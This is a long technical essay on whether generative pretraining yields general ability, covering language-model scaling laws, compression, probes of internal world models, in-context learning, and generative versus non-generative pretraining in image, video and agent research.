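OpenAI dropped the fine-tuning stage with GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) argues that for a system meant to learn many tasks, each pairing of a dataset with an objective is only one training example. Systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, and people could not easily build that many datasets by hand. Web pages already contain examples of many tasks, such as questions with answers, articles with summaries and sentences with translations. A user could get a summary from GPT-2 by writing "TL;DR:" after an article, because summaries on the web often follow that label. The summaries were weak, though the model had not been trained specifically to write them.

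GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested it with three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and an instruction with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The weights stayed fixed, so any learning from the examples took place within the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Across 42 benchmarks, average zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 outperformed specially trained models on some tasks but not on others, including SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two tests of language understanding.

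### Scaling laws

Making models larger was a calculated bet, because researchers had found that the loss falls predictably as training grows. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α,

where C is the computation used for training and the other symbols are fitted numbers. The same form described transformers trained on images, on video, on images paired with text and on mathematical problems. In each domain the best model size for a given amount of computation also followed a power law, with almost the same exponent everywhere. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports power laws for a model that generates images from coarse to fine, both in its loss and in how often it predicts the wrong token.

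Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence, so L∞ can be read as an estimate of the entropy and the power-law term as the avoidable part of the loss. The estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a model with zero KL divergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that L∞ is 1.5 bits per token, the avoidable part of the loss is 0.5 bits and α is 0.1. Ten times the computation reduces the avoidable part to 0.40 bits, and a thousand times reduces it to 0.25. The loss keeps falling for as long as the law holds, but each further improvement requires a multiple of all the computation used before.

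### The argument in four premises

A scaling law predicts the loss, and says nothing directly about whether a model can translate, program or plan. The case for general ability needs a further argument, which has four premises:

1. Lower loss eventually requires a model of whatever produced the text.
2. The text covers a great many tasks.
3. Prompting or light tuning can reach what the network has learned.
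4. The gains continue with scale.

If the third claim alone were false, a network could have abilities that nobody could use. If the second alone were false, the network would be specialized, like the review model with its sentiment unit.

Arithmetic shows why people find the first premise plausible. After "347 × 28 =", a network that guesses digits at random has a loss of about 13.3 bits on the four digits of 9716, while a network that can multiply has a loss of almost zero. But if such a product appears only once in a million tokens, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by 0.000013 bits per token, far less than a slight improvement in predicting commas. The word "eventually" therefore matters a lot, because training may make easier improvements first. It can also remove most of the 13.3-bit loss by memorising the products that people write most often.

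### Prediction and compression

Many researchers support the first premise by pointing out that prediction and compression are nearly the same task, since a good compressor gives shorter codes to likelier outcomes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys how far this correspondence extends.

Arithmetic coding turns any next-token model into a compressor. To encode "Dogs bark loudly", the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which gives "Dogs" a piece of length 1/1,024. It then divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and "bark" gets a sixteenth of it. After "loudly", the remaining piece has length 2⁻¹⁷, and at most 19 binary digits are needed to identify it. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the sentence. Averaged over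 many texts, the code length is the model's cross-entropy plus at most 2 bits per text, so *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats learning to compress well as equivalent to language modelling.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) tested how well a large language model could compress images and sound. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The image format PNG reached 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3%. This is good evidence that a language model can pick up regularities in data very different from ordinary prose. The comparison is less fair in practical terms, because the percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the receiver must already have it to decompress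 the data.

Researchers had built predictors from ordinary compression programs, but those predictors were poor. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that whether a good compressor also yields a good predictor depends on whether the compressor is monotone, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its code. If a next-token model's loss exceeds the entropy by δ bits, one can build a monotone compressor whose average code length exceeds the entropy by at most δ + 2 bits. Conversely, if a monotone compressor's average code length is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a next-token model whose loss is also within δ bits of it.

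The second construction feeds random bits to the decompressor. It produces a text that has a 17-bit code with probability at least 2⁻¹⁷, because that is the chance that the random bits begin with that code. The probability of "loudly" after "Dogs bark" is the share of random strings that decode to texts beginning "Dogs bark loudly", divided by the share that decode to texts beginning "Dogs bark". Checking every string would take far too long, but in a monotone code the strings for each beginning form one unbroken range, and a program can find both ends of it by binary search.

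If one-way functions exist, a text that compresses well can still be hard to predict when its bits come in an unfavorable order. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. Suppose each text is a string of 1,000 bits that look random, followed by the 100-bit key from which a program generated them. A compressor can store the key and regenerate the rest. A predictor that reads from left to right has to predict the 1,000 bits before it sees the key. It loses about one bit on each, so its total loss is at least ten times the length of the key.

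This limits the first premise. A text can come from a very simple process with a short description, even though no efficient next-token predictor comes near the minimum loss. Ordinary prose is not encrypted, but people often write down a result before its explanation or leave out the work that led to it. The compression argument also concerns only the probabilities a model assigns. Models with equal losses can store quite different information, as the VAEs with equal ELBOs but different codes did.

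### Evidence for internal world models

Researchers have to look inside a network or test it on something new to settle what it has modelled. They often ask whether it has a world model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that autoregressive language models lack such models in principle. Other researchers have looked for world models in settings where the right answer is known.

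The best-known case is the board game Othello, in which two players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board and turn over each other's pieces. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT trained on lists of moves, each written as the name of a square, without ever being shown a board. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Non-linear probes succeeded, but linear ones did badly. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probes' output matched a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

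*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe works when the pieces are labelled that way. Adding a suitable vector to the network's activity was enough to control its moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models of different designs and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board.

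Models trained on ordinary text provide similar evidence. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to read geographical position and calendar time from the activity of Meta's Llama-2. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can outdo people at tracking who and what is where in a natural narrative.

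A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network relies on it. The Othello interventions showed such reliance for Othello, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed. The same paper on entity tracking cites a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on routes through a city in 2024. It predicted the next step almost perfectly, but the street map implied by its behaviour made no spatial sense. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists failures in causal reasoning over several steps and in tracking changing states, and describes language models as often reactive instead of truly predictive.

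### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits give a sharper test because astronomers could predict them accurately before anyone knew the law behind them. Kepler predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the inverse square of the distance, and the same force explains much else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, using a small sample of true forces. If the network's internal representations had been organised around Newton's laws, this should have been easy.

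The network predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best matched its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the correct law all five times, so the task was possible.

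When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass hardly affects its path, yet the force on it is proportional to that mass. The test may therefore have asked for something the orbits do not contain. Vafa and colleagues addressed part of this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which fixes the mass, so that only the distance changed within a system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

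They gave a smaller version of the task to three general-purpose models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of their answers were poor, even though Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could do with a clearer question.

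An experiment with Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on only 100 labelled examples at a time. A network that represents the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 on this test, and one without pretraining scored 0.708. Pretraining lowered the score for telling different boards apart from 0.843 to 0.624. The pretrained network was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than boards with different legal moves (0.625). This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move, because two boards with the same legal moves require similar predictions. If the difference between them matters later, the network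 can still use the full list of moves.

Pretraining was still useful. It raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which player had more pieces on the board from 75.4% to 95.6%, and it helped on two similar tasks. So the network had learned a good deal about the board, but it did not use the state of the board as its basis for generalising from a few examples.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure with planets on how the data was presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. A network starts with random vectors for these tokens, so the vectors don't initially encode that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear map from the learned vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can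 hardly compute a distance or its square.

Liu and colleagues measured the problem on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

so eight times as many bins need about 11 times as much data for the same quality. They then fed in the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors.

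This fixed the map but did not produce Newton's law. A network that could see 100 past positions learned to fit ellipses. Linear probes read the size and shape of the orbit from its activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues let the network see just two positions, the result was reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

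2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration,

and the acceleration is the force divided by the mass. With only two points to go on, the network has to work out the force, whereas with 100 it can continue the curve.

The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better over many steps, because averaging over 100 points makes it less sensitive to noise. Lower error therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law. This counts against the strong form of the first premise, though an ellipse is a good model of a lone planet's orbit around a sun. Training finds a description that predicts the data it is given, and if several descriptions do so, the loss does not favour the one that carries over to new problems. More varied data, such as comets, moons and falling apples, might favour the force law, because the network would otherwise need a separate rule for each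 case. Neither experiment tested this. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of fine-tuning on forces.

### What the text covers and what a prompt can reach

The second premise is that the data is varied. The web contains recipes, proofs, court rulings and computer programs, and a network that has to predict all of them needs more than rules for product reviews. However, coverage is uneven. The loss weights each context by its frequency, so a skill that few people write about contributes little, and much of what people know how to do is never written down. Radford and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they applied their review model to Yelp. Its accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousand-fold. They suggest that the model had learned nothing from product reviews about hospitality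 or atmosphere, which matter in restaurant reviews.

For the third premise there is a theory of how prompting works. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A list of countries and capitals tends to go on being one. To predict the next token well, a network has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which they call the latent concept. With c for the concept,

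p(output|prompt) = Σ_c p(output|c, prompt) · p(c|prompt).

The examples in a prompt change p(c|prompt), the probability of the concept c given the prompt. Suppose 1% of documents are lists of capitals, and a line such as "France: Paris" is 20 times as probable in such a list as elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prompt is a list of capitals rises to 17% after one such line, 80% after two and 99% after three. The network then continues with capitals, though its weights have not changed. The concept has the same role as the latent variable of a VAE, except that nobody specified a prior or an encoder for it.

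To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with known concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned from examples in the prompt. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where a model did better with no examples than with a few. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

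Later work extended the theory. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a bound of log(N)/τ on the prediction error for one class of models, where N is the number of mixture components and τ is the context length. Doubling τ halves the bound, while increasing N from a thousand to a million only doubles it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian account to practical large language models.

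If prompting only selects among concepts learned in pretraining, it can't produce a skill the model never learned. But the survey also cites experiments in which transformers handled classes of function they had not seen in pretraining, so prompting may do more than select. A network's representations can also be hard to use. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model may build a representation while reading a prompt and yet be unable to use it in later predictions. The third premise holds for a wide range of familiar tasks, as GPT-3 showed, but a model that succeeds on them may still fail on tasks that need the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form, such as the force predictions.

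### Whether the gains continue

The scaling laws directly support the fourth premise, but only as it applies to the loss. Ability can improve even when the loss hardly does. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, image models fine-tuned to classify photographs kept getting better with size even as their generative loss levelled off. The multiplication example suggests that this happens because a useful skill may lower the loss by only a tiny fraction of a bit. For the same reason, nobody can tell from a loss curve which skill will appear next, or when.

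Text is also finite. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that extra computation is best split about equally between more parameters and more tokens, so 100 times the computation needs about 10 times the text. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but used more than four times as much text, and it performed better with about the same computation. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Llama 3 used about 15 trillion, a twentieth of that. By Hoffmann's rule, 20 times the text would support 400 times the computation, which would remove a little under half of the avoidable loss in the invented scaling law above. Developers can train on more data by repeating text, generating it with other models or adding images and sound, but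 a law fitted to fresh human text may not hold for any of these.

The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, particularly in mathematics and programming, but this improvement does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a test, such as a program that runs correctly or an answer that matches the known one. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A higher score may come from a better base model, more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer. Pretraining probably contributes even to the gains from reinforcement learning, since training cannot reinforce correct programs if the model never produces one. Measuring pretraining's share would require comparing base models of several sizes after giving each the same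 reinforcement learning and the same computation per answer.

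## The same claim tested on images, video and agents

Almost every strong language model was first trained with a generative objective, so there are few other training methods to compare it with in language. In vision, researchers have several successful ways to pretrain networks that cannot generate images. If learning to generate is a good route to general ability, a generative model should do at least as well as these networks when trained with similar amounts of data and computation.

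### Pretraining without generation

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which pictures belong together. SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a feature vector. If s_ab is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two matching copies a and b, the loss is

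−log [exp(s_ab/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ak/τ)],

where the sum runs over b and the copies of other photographs, and τ is a fixed number. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the match and 0.1 to each of two other pictures, the match gets a probability of 0.71 and the loss is 0.34 nats. The choice of alterations determines what the network learns to ignore. For example, changing the colours teaches it to rely less on colour. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) applies the same idea to photographs and their captions, which links its features to language.

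DINO, from researchers at Meta and Inria (2021), uses self-distillation and needs no contrasting pictures. A student network receives small crops of a photograph and learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives larger crops. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, a failure much like posterior collapse. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average of the teacher's outputs from each new one and making each output more sharply peaked.

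Like the older denoising autoencoders, a masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct a picture from a corrupted version, in this case one with most of its patches (typically 75%) hidden. Its usual squared-error loss trains it to predict one average reconstruction of the missing pixels, rather than a distribution from which to draw pictures. After training, developers normally keep the encoder and discard the decoder.

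A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also hides part of the input, but it predicts features instead of pixels. One encoder processes the visible part, a second encodes the target, and a predictor estimates the second set of features from the first. In Meta's I-JEPA for images (2023) and V-JEPA for video (2024), the second encoder is a moving average of the first, as in DINO, which helps prevent collapse.

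### The argument against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed JEPA in 2022 because he thought pixel prediction wastes capacity on unpredictable detail. In a video of a car approaching a junction lined with trees, whether the car will turn matters to a driver, but the moving leaves take up far more pixels. A pixel model has to account for the leaves, while an encoder trained with JEPA can leave them out of its features. The likelihood figures for small photographs fit this argument, since an image's class accounts for only a tiny fraction of the bits.

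However, completely random detail does not have to use much of a model's capacity, because under squared error the model can predict the average. Details that are hard but possible to predict, such as the exact texture of bark, take more capacity. Diffusion models can also represent several possible futures, so they do not have to blur together a car turning left and the same car turning right.

Predicting features has a drawback, because the model learns which details to discard before anyone knows what the later tasks will be. Small print, for example, may not matter for recognising a street but may be essential for reading a sign. The argument gives good reason to expect JEPA to learn more efficiently, but only experiments can show which details are worth keeping.

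### Image GPT

In 2020 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied GPT's method almost unchanged to images. They reduced photographs to between 32×32 and 64×64 pixels and their colours to a palette of 512, then trained transformers to predict one pixel at a time. Models with lower loss generally had better features, which is consistent with the case for generative pretraining. The best features were in the middle layers, presumably because the last layers converted them back into pixel predictions.

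A linear probe on Image GPT's features classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. On ImageNet, the largest model reached 72.0% with 6.8 billion parameters, while SimCLR reached 76.5% with about 375 million. OpenAI estimated that a smaller Image GPT took about 2,500 GPU-days to train, compared with 70 for a contrastive model with similar accuracy. Predicting pixels therefore taught the network a lot about objects, but it took far more compute than contrastive training.

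*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that early generative pretraining scaled promisingly but remained less effective than other methods. Even the developers of image generators began using features from DINO in their representation autoencoders. By 2025, however, generators were much larger, had learned from captioned data and could follow instructions, so researchers could test them by prompting.

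### Prompting a video generator

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 a picture as the first frame of a video and a written instruction for what should happen next. To detect edges, for example, they asked it to turn the edges into black outlines while the objects faded away. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

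Segmentation, one of the measured tasks, means marking which pixels belong to each object. Its usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 80 have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. Veo 3 scored 0.74 on 50 easy pictures, about the same as the image generator Nano Banana. On edge detection it scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialist model.

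These scores use the best result from ten attempts, and the segmentation score also uses the best frame, which nobody could pick without already knowing the answer. The maze scores also allow ten attempts. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes, and Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, solved 14%. If all mazes were equally difficult, Veo 3 would need to succeed on only 14% of individual attempts to reach its score, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 0.78. Repeated attempts are more useful for mazes than for segmentation, because a program can check whether a path crosses a wall.

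A language model also rewrote each instruction before Veo received it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudokus. They therefore tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, on its own, and it could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the pictures. This is good evidence that the video model contributed to those results. Performance still depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For completing random symmetrical patterns, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst.

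The method also works outside everyday scenes. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites a study in which video generators outlined anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later scan phases. Veo 3 thus has some general visual ability without having been trained for each task, but the tests did not compare generative pretraining with another form of pretraining.

### Vision Banana

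Prompted generators often score lower because their answers are in the wrong format. Gabeur and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning Nano Banana Pro, Google's proprietary image generator, to answer with precisely coloured pictures, and called the result Vision Banana. A prompt might assign yellow to skateboards and blue to people, and a program then assigns each output pixel to the category with the closest colour.

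Depth needs a more elaborate code. For a distance of d metres, the program first calculates

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻².

This gives 0.17 at 1 metre, 0.75 at 10 metres and 0.99 at 100 metres, so nearby objects get most of the range. Each value sets a position on a path along the edges of the colour cube, from black to white. Reversing both steps turns the picture back into distances.

Gabeur and colleagues mixed a small proportion of vision examples into the generator's original training data. None of these examples came from the training sets of the benchmarks used for testing. They call the tests "zero-shot transfer", although the model was trained on the same kinds of task with other data. The table compares it with systems tested under the same rule and with the best systems trained on a benchmark's own data. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

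| Test | Vision Banana | Best other system without in-domain training | Best system with in-domain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (19 classes in street scenes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| RefCOCOg (objects described in words) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| ReasonSeg (objects that require inference) | 79.3, with Gemini | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 65.0 (LISA) |
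| SA-Co/Gold (separate objects) | 47.5, with Gemini | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama) |

Vision Banana did better than SAM 3, Meta's specialist segmentation model, on street scenes that neither model had trained on. But SegMan-L was 14.3 points ahead of Vision Banana on Cityscapes, so specialised training still helps when suitable examples are available. On four depth datasets, Vision Banana's estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for an average of 92.9% of pixels, against 91.8% for Depth Anything 3. On nuScenes, a driving dataset not included in that average, its figure was 64.3%, against 84.0% for UniK3D, another specialist model.

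Fine-tuning did little harm to image generation. Human judges preferred Vision Banana to its base model in 53.5% of comparisons for text-to-image generation and 47.8% for image editing. But Vision Banana costs much more to run than a small specialist model.

These results are strong evidence that an image generator can become a capable vision system, but weaker evidence that its visual ability came from learning to generate images. Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, a multimodal language model trained on text and images before it was tuned for these tasks. Google's in-house models also labelled the web images used for fine-tuning, so some of the skill may have come from those models. On ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote indirect questions as explicit descriptions of objects, and on SA-Co/Gold, another Gemini model first checked whether the requested object was present.

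*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested generators without this fine-tuning, on up to 500 examples per benchmark. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg, compared with 62.5 for the best specialist system they ran. On manga drawings, it scored 55.9, compared with 18.0. The ability was therefore largely present before the tuning that produced Vision Banana. Specialist systems still scored higher on ordinary photographs with direct descriptions.

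Other generators did much worse on ReasonSeg. GPT-Image-2 scored 41.6, and the open models Qwen-Edit and FLUX.2-dev scored 25.2 and 21.8. Di and colleagues found that generators often redrew the scene instead of marking the original, or did not follow the instruction, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks visual knowledge. Even so, being able to make attractive pictures is evidently not enough for good perception. It is unclear why Nano Banana Pro does better, because training data is undisclosed.

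### A public version

In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with public data and two open generators from the FLUX.2 Klein family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The larger model scored 73.9 on Cityscapes without training on its data, above Vision Banana's 69.9. But the 73.9 came from a majority vote over 20 runs with different colour assignments. Single runs averaged 65.6, almost the same as SAM 3.

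The vote helped because the model often outlined the correct region but painted it the wrong colour. When Jadon and colleagues gave each predicted region its most common true label, the single-run score rose from 65.4 to 85.9. This relabelling is only a diagnostic because it uses the true labels, but it suggests that the generator locates object boundaries considerably better than its ordinary score indicates.

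On other tests, the larger model scored below Vision Banana, with 57.4 against 73.8 on RefCOCOg and 37.4 against 47.5 on SA-Co/Gold. Jadon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to weaker base models. The method therefore transfers to public systems but does not reproduce Vision Banana's results there.

The ReasonSeg experiments also measured how much a helper language model contributed. The smaller generator scored 18.5 before fine-tuning and 41.2 after. When the language model Gemma 4 rewrote the questions, those scores rose to 24.1 and 67.9. Fine-tuning and rewriting each raised the score much more when combined with the other. A ReasonSeg score with rewritten questions therefore reflects both systems and cannot show how much reasoning the image generator learned.

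Jadon and colleagues also compared frozen features with those of the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. This more directly compares what the networks learned during pretraining.

| Features | Finding objects | Matching parts of similar objects | Matching points across views |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 40.7 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B, before tuning | 52.5 | 59.3 | 25.6 |
| The same generator, after tuning | 56.3 | 61.9 | 30.5 |

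Before tuning, the generator was roughly level with DINOv3 on the first two tests and much worse on the third. Unlike DINOv3, it was trained with captions, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The result still weakens the older view that generators learn mostly texture and very little about objects.

### Comparing forms of video pretraining

*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a video generator with V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2, a masked autoencoder for video. The paper's system, GenCeption, starts from WAN 2.1, Alibaba's open text-to-video diffusion model. It takes the clean code of a real video, with the noise level set to zero, and produces the answer, such as the code of a depth map, in one pass instead of the usual 50 denoising steps.

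The original network predicts the flow-matching velocity, ε − x₀. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of this output, which brings the output closer to a clean code and speeds up fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all the networks in the table on the same 7,500 synthetic videos of people, then measured depth on three other datasets. Relative error is the error in depth divided by the true depth.

| Pretrained network | Parameters | Average relative error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 |
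|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 | 52.2% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 | 66.9% |
| WAN 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 0.122 | 85.8% |
| WAN 2.1 | 14 billion | 0.093 | 90.7% |

The smaller WAN model clearly outperformed VideoMAE V2 with only slightly more parameters. Size alone probably does not explain this, because increasing VideoMAE V2 from 0.6 to 1 billion parameters raised its accuracy by only 4.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues treat the result as suggestive evidence that the diffusion objective matters.

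But the comparison matched only the fine-tuning data. The networks differed in pretraining data and computation, and WAN had learned from captions. The comparison used the 2024 version of V-JEPA, though Meta had released the larger V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The task may also favour WAN, because its final layer already produces codes that a decoder can turn into detailed pictures. A fair test of the objectives would train both networks on the same captioned videos with the same amount of computation.

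Reusing an existing generator can save a great deal of labelled data. With some extra synthetic data, the 14-billion-parameter system reached a relative error of 0.071 after fine-tuning on 1.23 million frames, while the specialist VGGT-Ω reached 0.067 with about 600 million. But these counts leave out the videos used to pretrain WAN, so the roughly 500-fold difference in frames does not mean the whole process is 500 times as efficient.

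GenCeption could also label animals after fine-tuning on people, while a version with randomly initialised weights barely learned at all. WAN's pretraining therefore supplied knowledge that the small fine-tuning set did not, though these results don't show which part of the pretraining was responsible.

### Generating features instead of pictures

*UMM-JEPA* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison and combines the two sides of the dispute. The model generates a picture's features from its caption, in four grids that grow from 4 to 256 vectors. The target features come from SigLIP2, a frozen encoder trained with captions. A separate diffusion model can turn the predicted features into pixels, but pixel errors do not affect the main training.

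All the models started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The baseline was trained only to answer questions about images, while the generative models were also trained on 10 billion tokens of images and captions. The table gives average scores on 16 visual benchmarks, calculated from the published group averages.

| Training objective | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
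|---|---|---|
| Understanding only | 46.4 | 53.5 |
| Understanding only, with the extra data | 46.4 | – |
| Also generating discrete image codes | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| Also generating continuous latents | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| UMM-JEPA, generating SigLIP2 features | 51.7 | 56.5 |

UMM-JEPA raised the average from 46.36 to 51.71. Most of the gain came from the new objective, since the extra data had almost no effect when used only for captioning. But generating discrete image codes had already produced about three-quarters of this gain. Without an additional reconstruction task, UMM-JEPA scored 50.8, less than half a point above the model that generated discrete codes.

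The results changed after instruction tuning, when ordinary generation led the baseline by only about one point and UMM-JEPA led it by three. Predicting features may therefore have a more lasting benefit, though this comparison also includes the reconstruction task. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the picture with an unrelated one, UMM-JEPA's accuracy fell by 24.3 points and the baseline's fell by 20.7, which suggests that UMM-JEPA's answers depended more on the picture.

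The pretrained SigLIP2 encoder mattered more than any generative objective. When a simple image-input layer trained from scratch replaced it, the average score fell to about 26. This change removed the encoder's network as well as its pretraining, so the drop does not measure the effect of pretraining alone. Still, UMM-JEPA is evidence that generation can improve a system that has good visual features, but not that it can replace the methods that produced them.

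### Agents that practise in learned simulators

To be useful to an agent, a model has to predict the effects of the agent's actions. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a model of this kind, called a world model, around a VAE. For a car-racing game, the VAE compressed each frame to a code of 32 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next code from the current code and the action. A controller with only 867 parameters used the code and the recurrent network's state to choose how to drive. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to solve the game. With the code alone, it averaged 632.

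In a second game, based on Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned simulator. The controller had to survive as many time steps as possible by avoiding fireballs. When the researchers set the simulator's randomness low, the simulated monsters stopped firing. With no fireballs to avoid, the controller survived 2,086 steps in the simulator, but it survived only 193 in the real game, about as few as with random actions. A controller trained with more randomness survived 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

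The VAE also gave some support to LeCun's objection. It reproduced brick patterns on the walls in Doom but missed road tiles that mattered in the racing game, because reconstruction error did not depend on which details affected the score.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the approach further in the Dreamer series, beginning in 2019. Their model works much like a VAE extended through time. The encoder infers a latent state from each frame, and the prior for that state depends on the previous state and action. Training adds reward prediction to the VAE's reconstruction and KL terms. The agent then practises on short imagined sequences of latent states, without generating each frame.

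DreamerV3, published in 2023, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its performance depended more on learning to reconstruct observations than on learning to predict rewards and values. This is good evidence that learning to generate data can produce features useful for action, even when many details in the data are irrelevant to the task.

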